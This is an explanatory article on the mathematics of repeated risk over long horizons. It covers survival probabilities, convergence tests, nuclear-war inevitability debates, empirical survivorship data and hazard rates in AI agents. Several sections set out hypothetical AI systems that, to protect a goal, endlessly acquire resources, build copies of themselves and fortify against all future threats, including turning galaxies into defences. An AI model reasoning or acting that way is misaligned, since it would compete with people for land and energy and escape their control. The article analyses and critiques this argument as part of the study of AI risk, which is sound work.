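# Repeated risk over long horizons and the drive to reduce it toward zero

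## What is the argument from repeated risk?

The argument from repeated risk concerns an agent that wants to keep one object intact and can use resources to protect it. The object might be a statue, an archive or a whole civilisation, and the agent might be a person, an institution or an AI system. Destruction is permanent, and there is some chance of it every year. Over enough years, even a very small yearly chance makes the object's destruction nearly certain. Some writers on AI risk have concluded that a capable AI that wanted something to last would keep putting resources into protecting it, however safe it already was. If they are right, even an AI with a modest-sounding goal could end up competing with people for land, energy and raw materials.

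The argument from repeated risk combines arithmetic, which is easy to check, with a claim about what an agent would choose to do. That claim needs much more support than the arithmetic provides.

### The arithmetic of a constant risk

Some vocabulary first. An agent of the kind just described is a *guarding agent*. The *per-period risk*, written p, is the chance that the object perishes during one period (a year, in what follows), given that it has survived until then. The *survival probability*, written S, is the chance that the object still exists at a given time. If p is the same every year, the object gets through the first year with probability 1 − p, through the first two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through n years with probability

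S = (1 − p)^n

At a risk of 1% a year, S is about 37% after 100 years and about 0.004% after 1,000. The half-life, the time by which the object has an even chance of being gone, is 69 years. Cutting the risk to 0.1% a year stretches the timescale roughly tenfold, so S reaches 37% after 1,000 years instead of 100.

| Risk per year | Half-life | S after 100 years | S after 1,000 years | S after 10,000 years |
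|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In every row, the chance of survival S tends to zero as n grows. At a risk of 1% a year, it drops below one in a million after 1,375 years, and at 0.1% a year after about 13,800. S never reaches exactly zero on any date, so "loss is certain" is shorthand for a statement about this limit.

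Danger does not really arrive in yearly lumps, and it is often handier to treat time as continuous. Pollock, in *Hazard, Survival and Duration*, a set of econometrics notes, gets there by cutting each period into m equal parts with a risk of p/m in each. The chance of surviving t periods is then (1 − p/m)^(mt), and as m grows this tends to e^(−pt). The continuous counterpart of the per-period risk is the *hazard rate*, written h: the chance of loss per unit of time, given survival so far. With a constant hazard rate,

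S(t) = e^(−ht)

For small risks, the two formulas give nearly the same result. At 1% a year for 100 years, the discrete formula gives a 36.6% chance that the event never happens, and the continuous formula gives 36.8%. The half-life in the continuous version is about 0.69 divided by h.

Pollock points out that under a constant hazard, the time already spent waiting has no effect on how much longer the wait will be. A statue that has stood for 1,000 years under a known risk of 1% a year has the same 37% chance of lasting another century as a new statue under the same risk. An agent guarding the statue therefore faces the same prospect each year, however long it has succeeded, unless the hazard changes. A hazard that falls fast enough can leave some chance of the statue surviving forever.

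The argument also applies outside AI. Eubanks (2008) worked out conditions for surviving forever, using electronic data as the main example, and noted that the same analysis would apply to a species or a civilisation. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) start from the constant-risk result for any "individual entity" and ask whether copying could avoid it.

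### How writers on AI have put it

The claim about AI grew out of an older idea about means and ends. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something counteracts the tendency, because both help with almost any goal. In the example from his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a chess robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and gathering resources, even if they don't value those things for their own sake.

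That gives an agent a reason for some self-protection, but it doesn't yet explain why the agent would continue once it was very safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has used a cartoon broom to illustrate this further step.

Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, used an example from the film *Fantasia* in a Google talk published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose he does this by giving the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The score can't exceed 1, so filling a second cauldron would add nothing. But the broom chooses actions by their *expected* score, and since the only scores are 1 and 0, this equals the probability that the cauldron is full. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still raise that probability by up to 0.1 percentage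 points. Soares argued that if the broom has resources to spare, it will always look for ways to use them to raise the probability a little. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same cauldron in a 2016 talk at Stanford, and he drew the consequence more starkly. In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he imagines a robot with galactic-scale technology dumping vast amounts of water on the cauldron for a very slight gain in probability. He also has the broom build more brooms, so that the job still gets done if something happens to the first. He adds that the broom does this because extra brooms make a full cauldron a bit more likely, not because it has an urge to survive or reproduce.

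The broom's 99.9% figure, though, concerns a single fact and involves no passage of time, so the most the broom can gain from further work is the remaining 0.1 percentage point. A guarding agent with a *yearly* risk of 0.1% faces that risk again every year, which amounts to a 63% chance of loss over 1,000 years. The guarding agent can therefore gain far more by reducing its risk than the broom can.

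Yudkowsky and Soares discuss time explicitly in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* begins with human wants. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone hoards oxygen once there is enough to breathe. It is much harder to have enough wealth, or to satisfy the wish to improve the world. If one want can be fully satisfied and another can't, the combination can't be either. They expect the same of an AI with many goals, even if most of those goals needed no more than the output of one nuclear power plant.

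They think a single leftover goal could do this if the AI never fully satisfies it, or if the AI is never certain it has achieved it, as with the broom. They also give a separate case of an AI with one thing it "wishes to defend until the end of time". Such an AI, they write, would prefer that the universe's resources go into gathering matter and building defences, in case distant aliens turn up millions of years from now. This last case is the plainest form of the argument from repeated risk, because the threat is remote and unlikely in any given year, but the period of exposure has no end.

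Their smallest example is a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. They suggest it could probably still find ways to spend extra energy making sure the car was red and defending it so that nobody could ever paint it blue. The example combines two motives, and an agent could have either without the other. One is to check the paint again, which is the same problem as the broom's. The other is to keep off every future painter, which is a response to repeated risk.

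This reasoning is only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, describes the point about adding up satisfied and unsatisfied wants as a simplification of something harder to convey. The deeper point, they think, is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable pattern for a planning system than pushing a little and then stopping. This is also why they doubt that designers could make a very capable AI reliably content.

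Bostrom had made a similar case in 2012, with more attention to the resources that safeguards would require. He imagined a superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside a small region, such as its home planet. He argued that it would still have a reason to collect resources from far outside the region, because it could use them to build "ever-more robust defenses" around it. Self-replicating probes would let the agent expand with very little effort, since it would only have to build and launch one probe, whose descendants would carry out the rest of the expansion. Because each further safeguard would take fewer resources to add than the last, Bostrom thought the agent might well keep adding them indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns.

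### The argument in numbered premises

These are short passages in works about other things, and they leave several steps for the reader to supply. With the steps written in, the argument looks like this:

1. Unless the agent acts, the hazard rate stays above some positive level.
2. The horizon has no end. There is no final date after which the object is out of danger or its fate stops mattering.
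3. Spending can lower the hazard.
4. The agent values later survival: it would rather the object still existed in later years than not.
5. Nothing else has a better claim on the resources.

Conclusion: the agent keeps paying to lower the hazard, however low the hazard already is.

Suppose the agent considers stopping. If it does, the first two premises imply that the object's survival probability falls toward zero. By the third, spending a bit more would lower the hazard, which raises the chance of survival at every later date. By the fourth, the agent prefers that higher chance, and by the fifth, it has no reason to use the resources elsewhere. So it spends, and the same reasoning applies the next year.

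Over a long horizon, even tiny reductions in risk can look worthwhile. Suppose an agent could cut the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. This would raise its chance of surviving the coming year by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it would raise its chance of surviving 10,000 years from about 1 in 22,000 to better than 1 in 3.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives a formal result that supports the argument. It models agents that have limited budgets and weigh reward against survival. As the time horizon grows without bound, an agent in the model comes to prefer the safe action in the short term if that action increases the probability of survival even slightly. With a finite horizon, an agent whose budget is above a certain threshold takes the action with the highest expected reward, regardless of the effect on its survival, and this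 threshold falls as the final date approaches. The result concerns the agent's own survival, not that of an object it guards, so it is closely related to the argument but doesn't prove it.

The fifth premise is easy to miss because the examples assume it. Soares's broom has "extra resources lying around", and its score depends only on the cauldron. A person in the same workshop would also care about not flooding the floor or killing somebody. Bostrom states the condition explicitly in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could repeatedly test whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specification. Each round of testing is worth much less than the one before. The agent keeps testing anyway, but only while no alternative action has a higher expected utility.

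### Certain loss and continued spending

The argument from repeated risk involves the claim that the object is certain to be lost some day and the separate claim that the agent keeps acting to protect it. The second does not follow from the first, because the certainty of loss is not by itself a motive to protect the object.

If a hazard stays above some positive level forever, the object and its surroundings are enough to make loss certain, whether or not anybody cares. A sandcastle below the high-tide line will be washed away, but the child who built it may happily go home for tea. The conclusion that the child will stay and build sea walls requires the third, fourth and fifth premises: that walls would help, that the child wants the castle to be there tomorrow, and that going home for tea is not the better option.

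The claim about motive also doesn't depend on loss being certain. A caretaker who must protect a statue for 50 years, with a 1% risk of losing it each year, has about a 60% chance of success even if she does nothing. She may still find it worth paying for a fence. Similarly, the broom keeps working even when it is 99.9% sure that it has already succeeded.

Even where both claims are true, spending on protection may still leave eventual disaster certain. Suppose protection can reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% but no further. The agent's chance of lasting forever remains zero, though its half-life rises from 69 years to 693. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the agent wants.

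In the numbered argument, "keeps paying" also leaves the amount open. It could describe a museum that pays the same night guard every year for as long as the museum stands, or an AI that turns one galaxy after another into fortifications. Yudkowsky and Soares have the larger amount in mind, since the AI they describe would rather use all of the universe's resources for defence than leave any for other uses.

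## When does a repeated risk make loss certain?

The first premise of the argument from repeated risk is that the hazard stays above some positive level. Over an endless horizon, this is sufficient to make loss certain, but not necessary. A risk that shrinks every year toward zero can still destroy the object eventually with probability 1. If the risk shrinks fast enough, the object has a positive chance of surviving forever, and there is an exact test for how fast that must be.

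### The convergence test

Let p_t be the per-period risk in year t. The chance of surviving n years is

S(n) = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Every p_t must be below 1, since a single year of guaranteed destruction would reduce S(n) to zero. Whether loss is certain then depends on the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … over all years. If this sum is finite, S(n) stays above some positive number however large n gets. If it grows without limit, S(n) tends to zero.

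The infinite case is easier to prove. For any x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). Applying this to each factor shows that S(n) is at most e^(−(p_1 + … + p_n)). When the sum grows without limit, this bound tends to zero, so S(n) does too.

Suppose the yearly risks have a finite sum. For two years with risks a and b, the chance of surviving both is (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Similarly, the chance of surviving any run of years is at least 1 minus the sum of their risks. Because the total is finite, the risks after some year N add up to less than one half, so an object that survives through year N has a better than even chance of lasting forever. Its chance of surviving through year N is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is also positive. The chance of surviving forever is the product of these two chances and is therefore positive.

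The proof also shows that no finite stretch of years determines which of the two cases applies. A terrible first century might cut the object's chance of survival to one in a million, but it can't make a finite sum of risks infinite.

In continuous time the test is even simpler. The *cumulative hazard* is the hazard rate added up over time, and X is its total over all time. In each short interval dt, the survival probability loses a fraction h × dt of its current value. Pollock gives the resulting formula for a hazard that varies: S(t) is e raised to minus the cumulative hazard up to t. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply it to catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero. The chance that civilisation never suffers one is

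S(∞) = e^(−X)

which is positive exactly when X is finite. A total of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of surviving forever, a total of 1 gives 37%, and a total of 10 gives about 1 in 22,000.

### Three falling risks

Suppose the risk in year t is 1/(t + 1), so that it is one in two in the first year, one in three in the second and one in four in the third. The chance of surviving year t is then t/(t + 1), and

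S(n) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The object has a 1% chance of surviving 99 years and a one in a million chance of surviving 999,999. By then the yearly risk is itself only one in a million, but S is still on its way to zero.

Loss is certain in this sequence even without the high risks of the first few years. If an object enters late, when the yearly risk has already dropped to one in 1,000, its chance of survival halves after 999 years, halves again over the next 1,998, and again over the 3,996 after that. Each halving takes twice as long as the last, but the halvings never stop, so the chance of survival falls toward zero.

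Squaring the risk changes the outcome. If the risk in year t is 1/(t + 1)^2, the first year carries a risk of one in four, the second one in nine, and so on. The chance of surviving year t is t(t + 2)/(t + 1)^2, and the product again cancels almost entirely, leaving

S(n) = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

Nearly all of the risk comes early. The chance of avoiding loss is 75% after one year, about 50.5% after 100, and never below 50%.

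The third example is a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by 1% of itself each year, to 0.99%, then 0.9801%, and so on. These yearly risks add up to 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the chance of surviving forever is close to e^(−1), or 37%. A constant 1% risk would reach the same total in a century.

| Risk in year t | S after 10 years | S after 100 years | S after 1,000 years | S forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
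| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)^2 | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |
| 1%, shrinking by 1% of itself a year | 91% | 53% | 37% | 37% |

When a risk shrinks by a fixed fraction each year, the yearly risks add up to the first year's risk divided by that fraction. If the first year's risk is 1%, a decline of 10% a year gives a total of 0.1 and a 90% chance of surviving forever. A decline of 0.1% a year gives a total of 10 and a chance of about 0.004%. Both totals are finite, so loss isn't certain in either case, but in the second it is nearly certain.

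In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety policy lowers the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)^2, while advancing technology raises it in proportion to (1 + t)^k. The total hazard, X, is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1. With k = 0.5, X is 2 and civilisation has a 14% chance of surviving forever. With k = 1.5, the chance is zero. The hazard falls toward zero in both cases, so an observer who saw only that it was falling every year couldn't tell whether civilisation had any chance of surviving forever.

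### Is nuclear war inevitable?

The difference between a positive risk and a risk with a positive floor mattered in an older debate about nuclear war. The British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow made an early claim of inevitability in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960). He thought scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. He expected this within ten years at most if there was no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race accelerated and other countries joined it.

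Snow's argument depends more on the number of bombs than on the number of years. If each of 1,000 bombs has an independent 0.1% chance of going off within a decade, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 10,000 bombs, it is 99.995%. Large stockpiles could therefore make an explosion nearly certain by a given date, but only if the chance for each bomb is high enough, and Snow didn't estimate that chance. His conditions held only in part, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban in 1963. No nuclear bomb went off by accident or in an attack during the ten years he named.

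Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, set out the argument from yearly risk in full in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985). He described the world as in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move from either state to the other, as it did in 1914 and 1918 and again in 1939 and 1945. Hellman argued that people should now assume a global war would end civilisation. Under that assumption, global war is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one the world can enter but never leave.

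He compared deterrence to repeated Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of being shot is 66.5% within six pulls and 97.4% within 20. Adding chambers would only delay the shot. He concluded that war was a mathematical certainty, however small its probability, "so long as it stays bigger than zero".

This is wrong as stated. War is certain if the yearly risk stays above some *fixed* positive number, such as one in a million, but not necessarily if the risk only stays above zero. For example, a risk of 1/(t + 1)^2 in year t, counting from t = 1, is always above zero but leaves the world an even chance of escaping war forever. Hellman considered changing risks but dismissed them in half a sentence, writing that it didn't matter "whether the probability varies with time". His roulette examples all have a constant risk, so they don't support that step.

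Hellman wrote that moving to a lower-risk strategy would not save civilisation in the long run, and that the only way out was a third state, a "world beyond war", from which war was no longer reachable. He was right that a single reduction to a new constant level of risk only delays the loss. But if the risk keeps falling, civilisation can have a chance of surviving permanently, even if the risk never reaches zero.

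In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) calculated the eventual probability of war from a starting risk and a yearly reduction factor. If the factor is constant, the probability stays below 1 whatever the starting risk, but without any reduction it goes to 1. This agrees with the convergence test, since yearly risks that shrink by a constant fraction always have a finite sum. A working-paper version dates from 1986, a year after Hellman's article.

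Avenhaus and colleagues also considered efforts to reduce risk that weaken over time. If the proportion by which the risk falls each year itself declines at a constant rate, the eventual probability of war returns to 1, even though each year is safer than the last. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year, the first cut removes 1% of it, and each later cut is 1% smaller than the one before. The cuts add up to a finite total, so, by the same convergence test used for the risks, the product of the factors (1 − cut) stays above a positive number, here about 0.37. The yearly risk therefore never drops below about 0.37%, a level at which civilisation has a half-life of roughly 190 years.

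The probability of eventual war can be below 1 but still very close to it. If the risk starts at 10% a year and falls by 1% of its current level each year, the chance of avoiding war forever is less than 1 in 20,000. If it falls by 10% each year instead, the chance is about 36%.

Hellman's later work relies more on finite periods. *Nuclear War*, his chapter for a book on preventing such a war, repeats that a lower probability changes the timescale and not the outcome, this time using a 600-chambered revolver as the example. But it also says that many small daily risks, added up over a century, made war "virtually inevitable". That claim depends on the size of the risk, so no theorem about infinite time can establish it. A 95% chance of war within 100 years would require a constant risk of about 3% a year. Hellman later estimated the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, within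 a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. Over a century, the central estimate gives a 63% chance of war, and the range gives 26% to 95%. All of these chances are alarming, but only the top of the range fits the phrase "virtually inevitable".

Hellman has since allowed the risk to vary, too. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) judged that the world had been playing its version of Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and once a year during the war. If each pull carries a one in six chance, the yearly risk rose from about 1.2% to nearly 17%. Each year at the higher level would cut the chance of long-run survival by a sixth, but it would not affect whether the total risk over all future years is finite, which depends on what happens after the war.

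The historical record can't settle whether the annual risk of nuclear war is constant or falling. Hellman compared the first 66 years of nuclear deterrence to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails, with heads standing for nuclear war, and noted how hard it is to estimate the chance of heads from such a run. Telling a constant risk from a falling one is harder still. A constant risk of 1% a year makes war certain eventually, while a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by 1% of itself each year leaves a 37% chance of permanent peace. Yet the probability of 66 peaceful years in a row is similar in both cases, at 52% for the constant risk and 61% for the falling one.

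### Declining risks and independence

The same disagreement came up in a 2008 online discussion of death. One commenter asked whether the probability of persisting forever was 1, and claimed that if it wasn't, it had to be 0. The commenter reasoned that if all of someone's backup plans could fail at once, they eventually would, however small the probability.

Another commenter answered that some process might make the chance of destruction decline exponentially, so that the total risk stayed finite. He added that known physics seemed to rule this out, because of the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics, but he wouldn't assign it zero probability. He was right about the mathematics, but whether real hazards can decline like this is a separate question.

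Another reply used the example of random walks. A random walk on a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually. On a three-dimensional grid, the walk could return after any even number of steps, but the chance that it ever does is only about 34%. The results differ because the chance of being at the starting point after n steps falls off like 1/n in two dimensions, which adds up to an infinite total, and like 1/n^1.5 in three, which adds up to a finite one.

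A further reply suggested that the risk needs to fall faster than 1/n, which is nearly right. A hazard rate of 1/(t × ln t), where ln is the natural logarithm and t starts at e (about 2.7), falls faster than 1/t. But the chance of surviving to time t, S(t), is then 1/ln t, which still tends to zero. It falls so slowly that the object has a 5% chance of surviving a billion years. A hazard rate of 1/t^1.01 has a finite total, but if it starts at t = 1, that total is 100, and the chance of surviving forever is about 1 in 10^43.

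The 1-or-0 claim doesn't require the risks in different years to be independent, though the commenter who proposed exponential decline thought it did. Each year's risk is conditional on survival so far, so the product formula holds even if one year affects the next. For example, a near miss might make the guards more careful, or a fire might weaken a building and make the next storm more dangerous. As long as the conditional risk never falls below a fixed ε > 0, S(n) is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero.

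Connections between years can keep loss from being certain only by lowering the yearly risk, given survival so far. Hellman's third state, a world beyond war, is an example. Suppose that each year of armed defence carries a 1% chance of war and a 2% chance of a permanent move to the third state. The danger during armed defence never changes, but the probability that war ever happens is only one in three. The longer the world has gone without war, the more likely it is to have already reached the safe state, so its yearly risk, given survival so far, keeps falling.

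### What "certain" leaves open

A constant risk of one in a billion a year makes loss mathematically certain over unlimited time, but the expected wait is a billion years. An object under this risk has a 99.9% chance of surviving its first million years and a 37% chance of surviving its first billion.

A long expected wait can be misleading in the other direction, because an event that is centuries away on average can still have a substantial chance of happening within a lifetime. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman considers a 1 in 500 risk of world war each year, which gives an expected wait of 500 years. He says that a child with a life expectancy of 80 years would face a risk close to one in six. The exact figure is 14.8%, closer to one in seven, but his point still holds.

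Loss can be certain even when the expected wait for it is infinite. If the risk in year t is 1/(t + 1), the object has an even chance of surviving its first year and will eventually be lost with probability 1. But the expected number of years it survives is the sum of its chances of lasting to the end of each year, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. The average is infinite because of rare but very long survivals.

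An agent guarding an object can't tell which of two prospects is better just by knowing whether loss is certain. Suppose it can choose between a constant risk of one in a billion a year and a risk of 1/(t + 1)^2 in year t. The constant risk makes loss certain, while the other gives the object an even chance of lasting forever. Yet for nearly 700 million years, the object is more likely to still exist under the constant risk. Only an agent that cared a great deal about what happens after that would choose the other prospect, which carries a one-in-four risk of loss in the first year.

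## Do the risks facing long-lived things fall with time?

The convergence test gives the speed at which a risk must fall for an object to have some chance of lasting forever. Whether real risks fall that fast, or at all, is an empirical question. Observations cover only finite periods, but researchers have used records of when species, companies and empires began and ended to measure how risk changes with age.

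### Species, firms and empires

Researchers usually test whether risk falls with age by plotting a survivorship curve, which shows the share of a group of similar things that survives to each age, with the share on a logarithmic scale. If the hazard is constant, the group loses the same fraction of its remaining members in every period, so the curve is a straight line. The curve flattens if the hazard falls with age and steepens if it rises.

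In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a group's members face the same risk of extinction however long they have existed. He restated the finding in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (Van Valen, 1979), reporting that the probability of extinction was constant, within observed error, in all or almost all of the ecologically similar groups for which he had data. The rate differs between groups, but within a group an old genus is about as likely to die out in the next million years as a new one.

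Biologists still dispute this law. *Origins of Biodiversity*, a review, describes evidence that age affects extinction risk, with older groups safer in some cases and more at risk in others. The effect of age may also depend on conditions. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports no effect in the calmer periods before and after the end-Permian mass extinction, but a strong one during it, when older insect lineages were more likely to disappear. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports a similar result for the dinosaurs' last ten million years. Long survival in ordinary conditions may therefore be a poor guide to survival in a crisis.

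A genus also differs from a statue because it lasts as long as any one of its species does. In *A Hierarchical View of the Shape of Survivorship Curves*, Simpson (2006) described a model in which all species die out independently at the same rate, yet the survivorship curve for genera still flattens with age. This happens because older genera tend to have accumulated more species, which makes them less likely to die out.

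The largest of these datasets for firms comes from *The mortality of companies*, in which Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies using records from 1950 to 2009. They found a roughly constant hazard and a half-life of about a decade, whatever the business sector. Many firms were still trading when the records stopped. Leaving them out makes lifespans look too short and raises the estimated hazard from 5.8% to 9.9% a year.

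Fewer firms died in their first few years on the market than a constant hazard predicts, and more may last for a very long time. A firm counts as dead here once it stops reporting sales under its own name. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8%. Someone who wanted a company's factories and staff to carry on might not count most of the mergers as losses, so the decade-long half-life is weak evidence of how long those would last.

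The evidence on empires is thinner. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that the lifetimes of empires across more than three millennia fit a pattern in which the risk of collapse is the same at any age. The sample had 41 empires with a mean lifetime of 220 years, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. This implies a risk of about 0.45% a year.

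Scheffer and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with two larger datasets of premodern states and got a different result. According to Resilience, a sustainability website, they found that the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found that in some countries the risk started high, fell to a steadier level, and later rose. Of all these records, only those of some fossil groups clearly show that older members are safer, and even there the reason may be unrelated to age.

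### Why a group's risk can fall when no member's does

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 statues, half are granite and half are unfired clay. Each granite statue has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed in any year and each clay one a 10% chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, the group loses about 5% of its members. After ten years, most of the clay statues have gone, and the yearly loss is down to 2.7%. After 50 years, only two or three clay statues remain among some 475 granite ones, and the yearly loss is about 0.15%. A researcher who didn't know what the statues were made of would see them apparently growing safer with age, even though no statue's risk had changed.

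*A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) traces this effect to a 1963 paper by Proschan on mixtures of things with different constant hazards. In the statue example, the group's risk falls toward the 0.1% risk for granite but never below it. Selection among unequal members can't take a group's risk to zero unless some members have risks arbitrarily close to zero.

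Survivorship bias may also explain why older genera in the fossil record are less likely to go extinct. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, a preprint by Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), presents a model in which each marine genus gets a random, lifelong "toughness" at birth. At each extinction event, the model removes the weakest genera, up to the number that really died. This produced the right trend but made old genera too safe, since a genus that had survived one disaster was certain to survive any milder one. The researchers then added luck that varied from event to event. With one adjustable number for the amount of luck, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed survival rates. In the fitted model, bad luck caused slightly more than half of all extinctions.

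Letting toughness grow or shrink with age as well barely improved the fit. The better survival of old genera across the whole record is therefore no evidence that genera become harder to kill as they age, though some may.

A straight survivorship curve can hide differences between members too. In simulations, Van Valen mixed equal numbers of groups with different constant extinction rates, and found that the bend in the curve was hard to detect if the rates differed by less than a factor of about three. Fox and Moya-Laraño (2003), in *Why organisms show late-life mortality plateaus*, argued that mortality will level off at high ages whenever lifespan depends on many genetic and environmental factors, so a plateau alone reveals little about the biology. Likewise, individual states could have kept weakening after 200 years while the weakest of them disappeared, leaving the average risk flat.

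### The dispute over AI agents

A recent argument about AI systems concerned this problem. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, gives AI agents tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If so, the horizon is a half-life, and an agent with an even chance of finishing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance at two hours and 12.5% at three.

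If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because three periods with an 80% chance of success each give about a 51% chance overall. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the 80% horizons in METR's data were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Success therefore drops faster over short tasks, and more slowly over long ones, than it would under a constant hazard.

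In February 2026, Ord abandoned his constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard, less than 1 for a falling hazard and more than 1 for a rising one. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

But tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, just as statues can differ in material. Ord noted this in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) showed how much it matters. In one of Zhao's examples, the success curve is the same whether the tasks' hazards fall, stay constant or rise. More data of the same kind couldn't distinguish these cases.

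Running each task more than once can show how much an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all hour-long tasks. It will succeed twice in a row on the same task 25% of the time if every task is a coin toss for it, but 50% of the time if it can always do half of the tasks and never do the others. With some further assumptions, the gap between the single and double success rates can be used to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls within a task.

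When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard. In the earlier of two data releases, the results for all five of the most capable models suggested a rising hazard. The results from the later release were less clear, and none of its ten leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao included only tasks that humans had been timed on. The estimates also assume that a short task behaves like the start of a long one, which nobody can check without observing the same task at several lengths. The data don't yet establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

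### An agent unsure of its own hazard

When an agent guards a single object, its uncertainty about the hazard has the same effect as a mixed group, because the agent must average over the hazards it might face.

Suppose the agent knows that its hazard h is constant but doesn't know how large it is. It spreads its credence (its degree of belief) over all positive values of h, in an exponential distribution with mean k. The density at each value is then (1/k) × e^(−h/k). For a given h, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−ht). Averaging over all the values from zero to infinity gives

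S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou used this result in 1998 to explain why people and animals discount delayed rewards the way they do, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* recounts. The longer the delay, the more likely the reward is to be lost, but when the size of the hazard is unknown, that likelihood grows more and more slowly.

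The table compares an agent that knows its hazard is 1% a year with one whose credence has a mean of 1%.

| Years survived | S, hazard known to be 1% | S, hazard uncertain with mean 1% | Uncertain agent's estimate of its hazard, if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 1% | 0.01% |

The figures in the last column come from k/(1 + kt), the mean of the agent's credence after t years. Each year of survival is stronger evidence against high hazards than against low ones, so the agent shifts its credence toward the low ones. The hazard itself doesn't change. If it was 1% at the start, it is still 1% after 10,000 lucky years, and the agent's estimate is too low.

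Under this credence, an object that has survived t years has an even chance of lasting another t + 1/k years. With a mean of 1%, that is 100 years for a new object and 1,100 years for one that has already lasted 1,000. This resembles the Lindy effect, which *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines as an expected remaining life proportional to current age. Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) showed that uncertainty about the size of the hazard can produce the effect even when the hazard is constant, and sometimes even when it is rising.

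Loss remains certain, because the chance of survival, 1/(1 + kt), tends to zero. The object would eventually be lost at any hazard rate the agent considers possible, so averaging over those rates doesn't change this. But the expected duration is infinite, because it is 1/h for a known hazard rate h, and the agent gives enough weight to rates very close to zero that the average of 1/h has no finite value. This result depends heavily on the very small rates. If the agent became sure that the rate was at least 0.1% a year, the expected duration would be at most 1,000 years.

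Similarly, in discrete time, an agent that thinks every yearly risk between 0 and 1 is equally likely has the same chance of surviving n years as one facing the falling risk of 1/(t + 1) discussed earlier.

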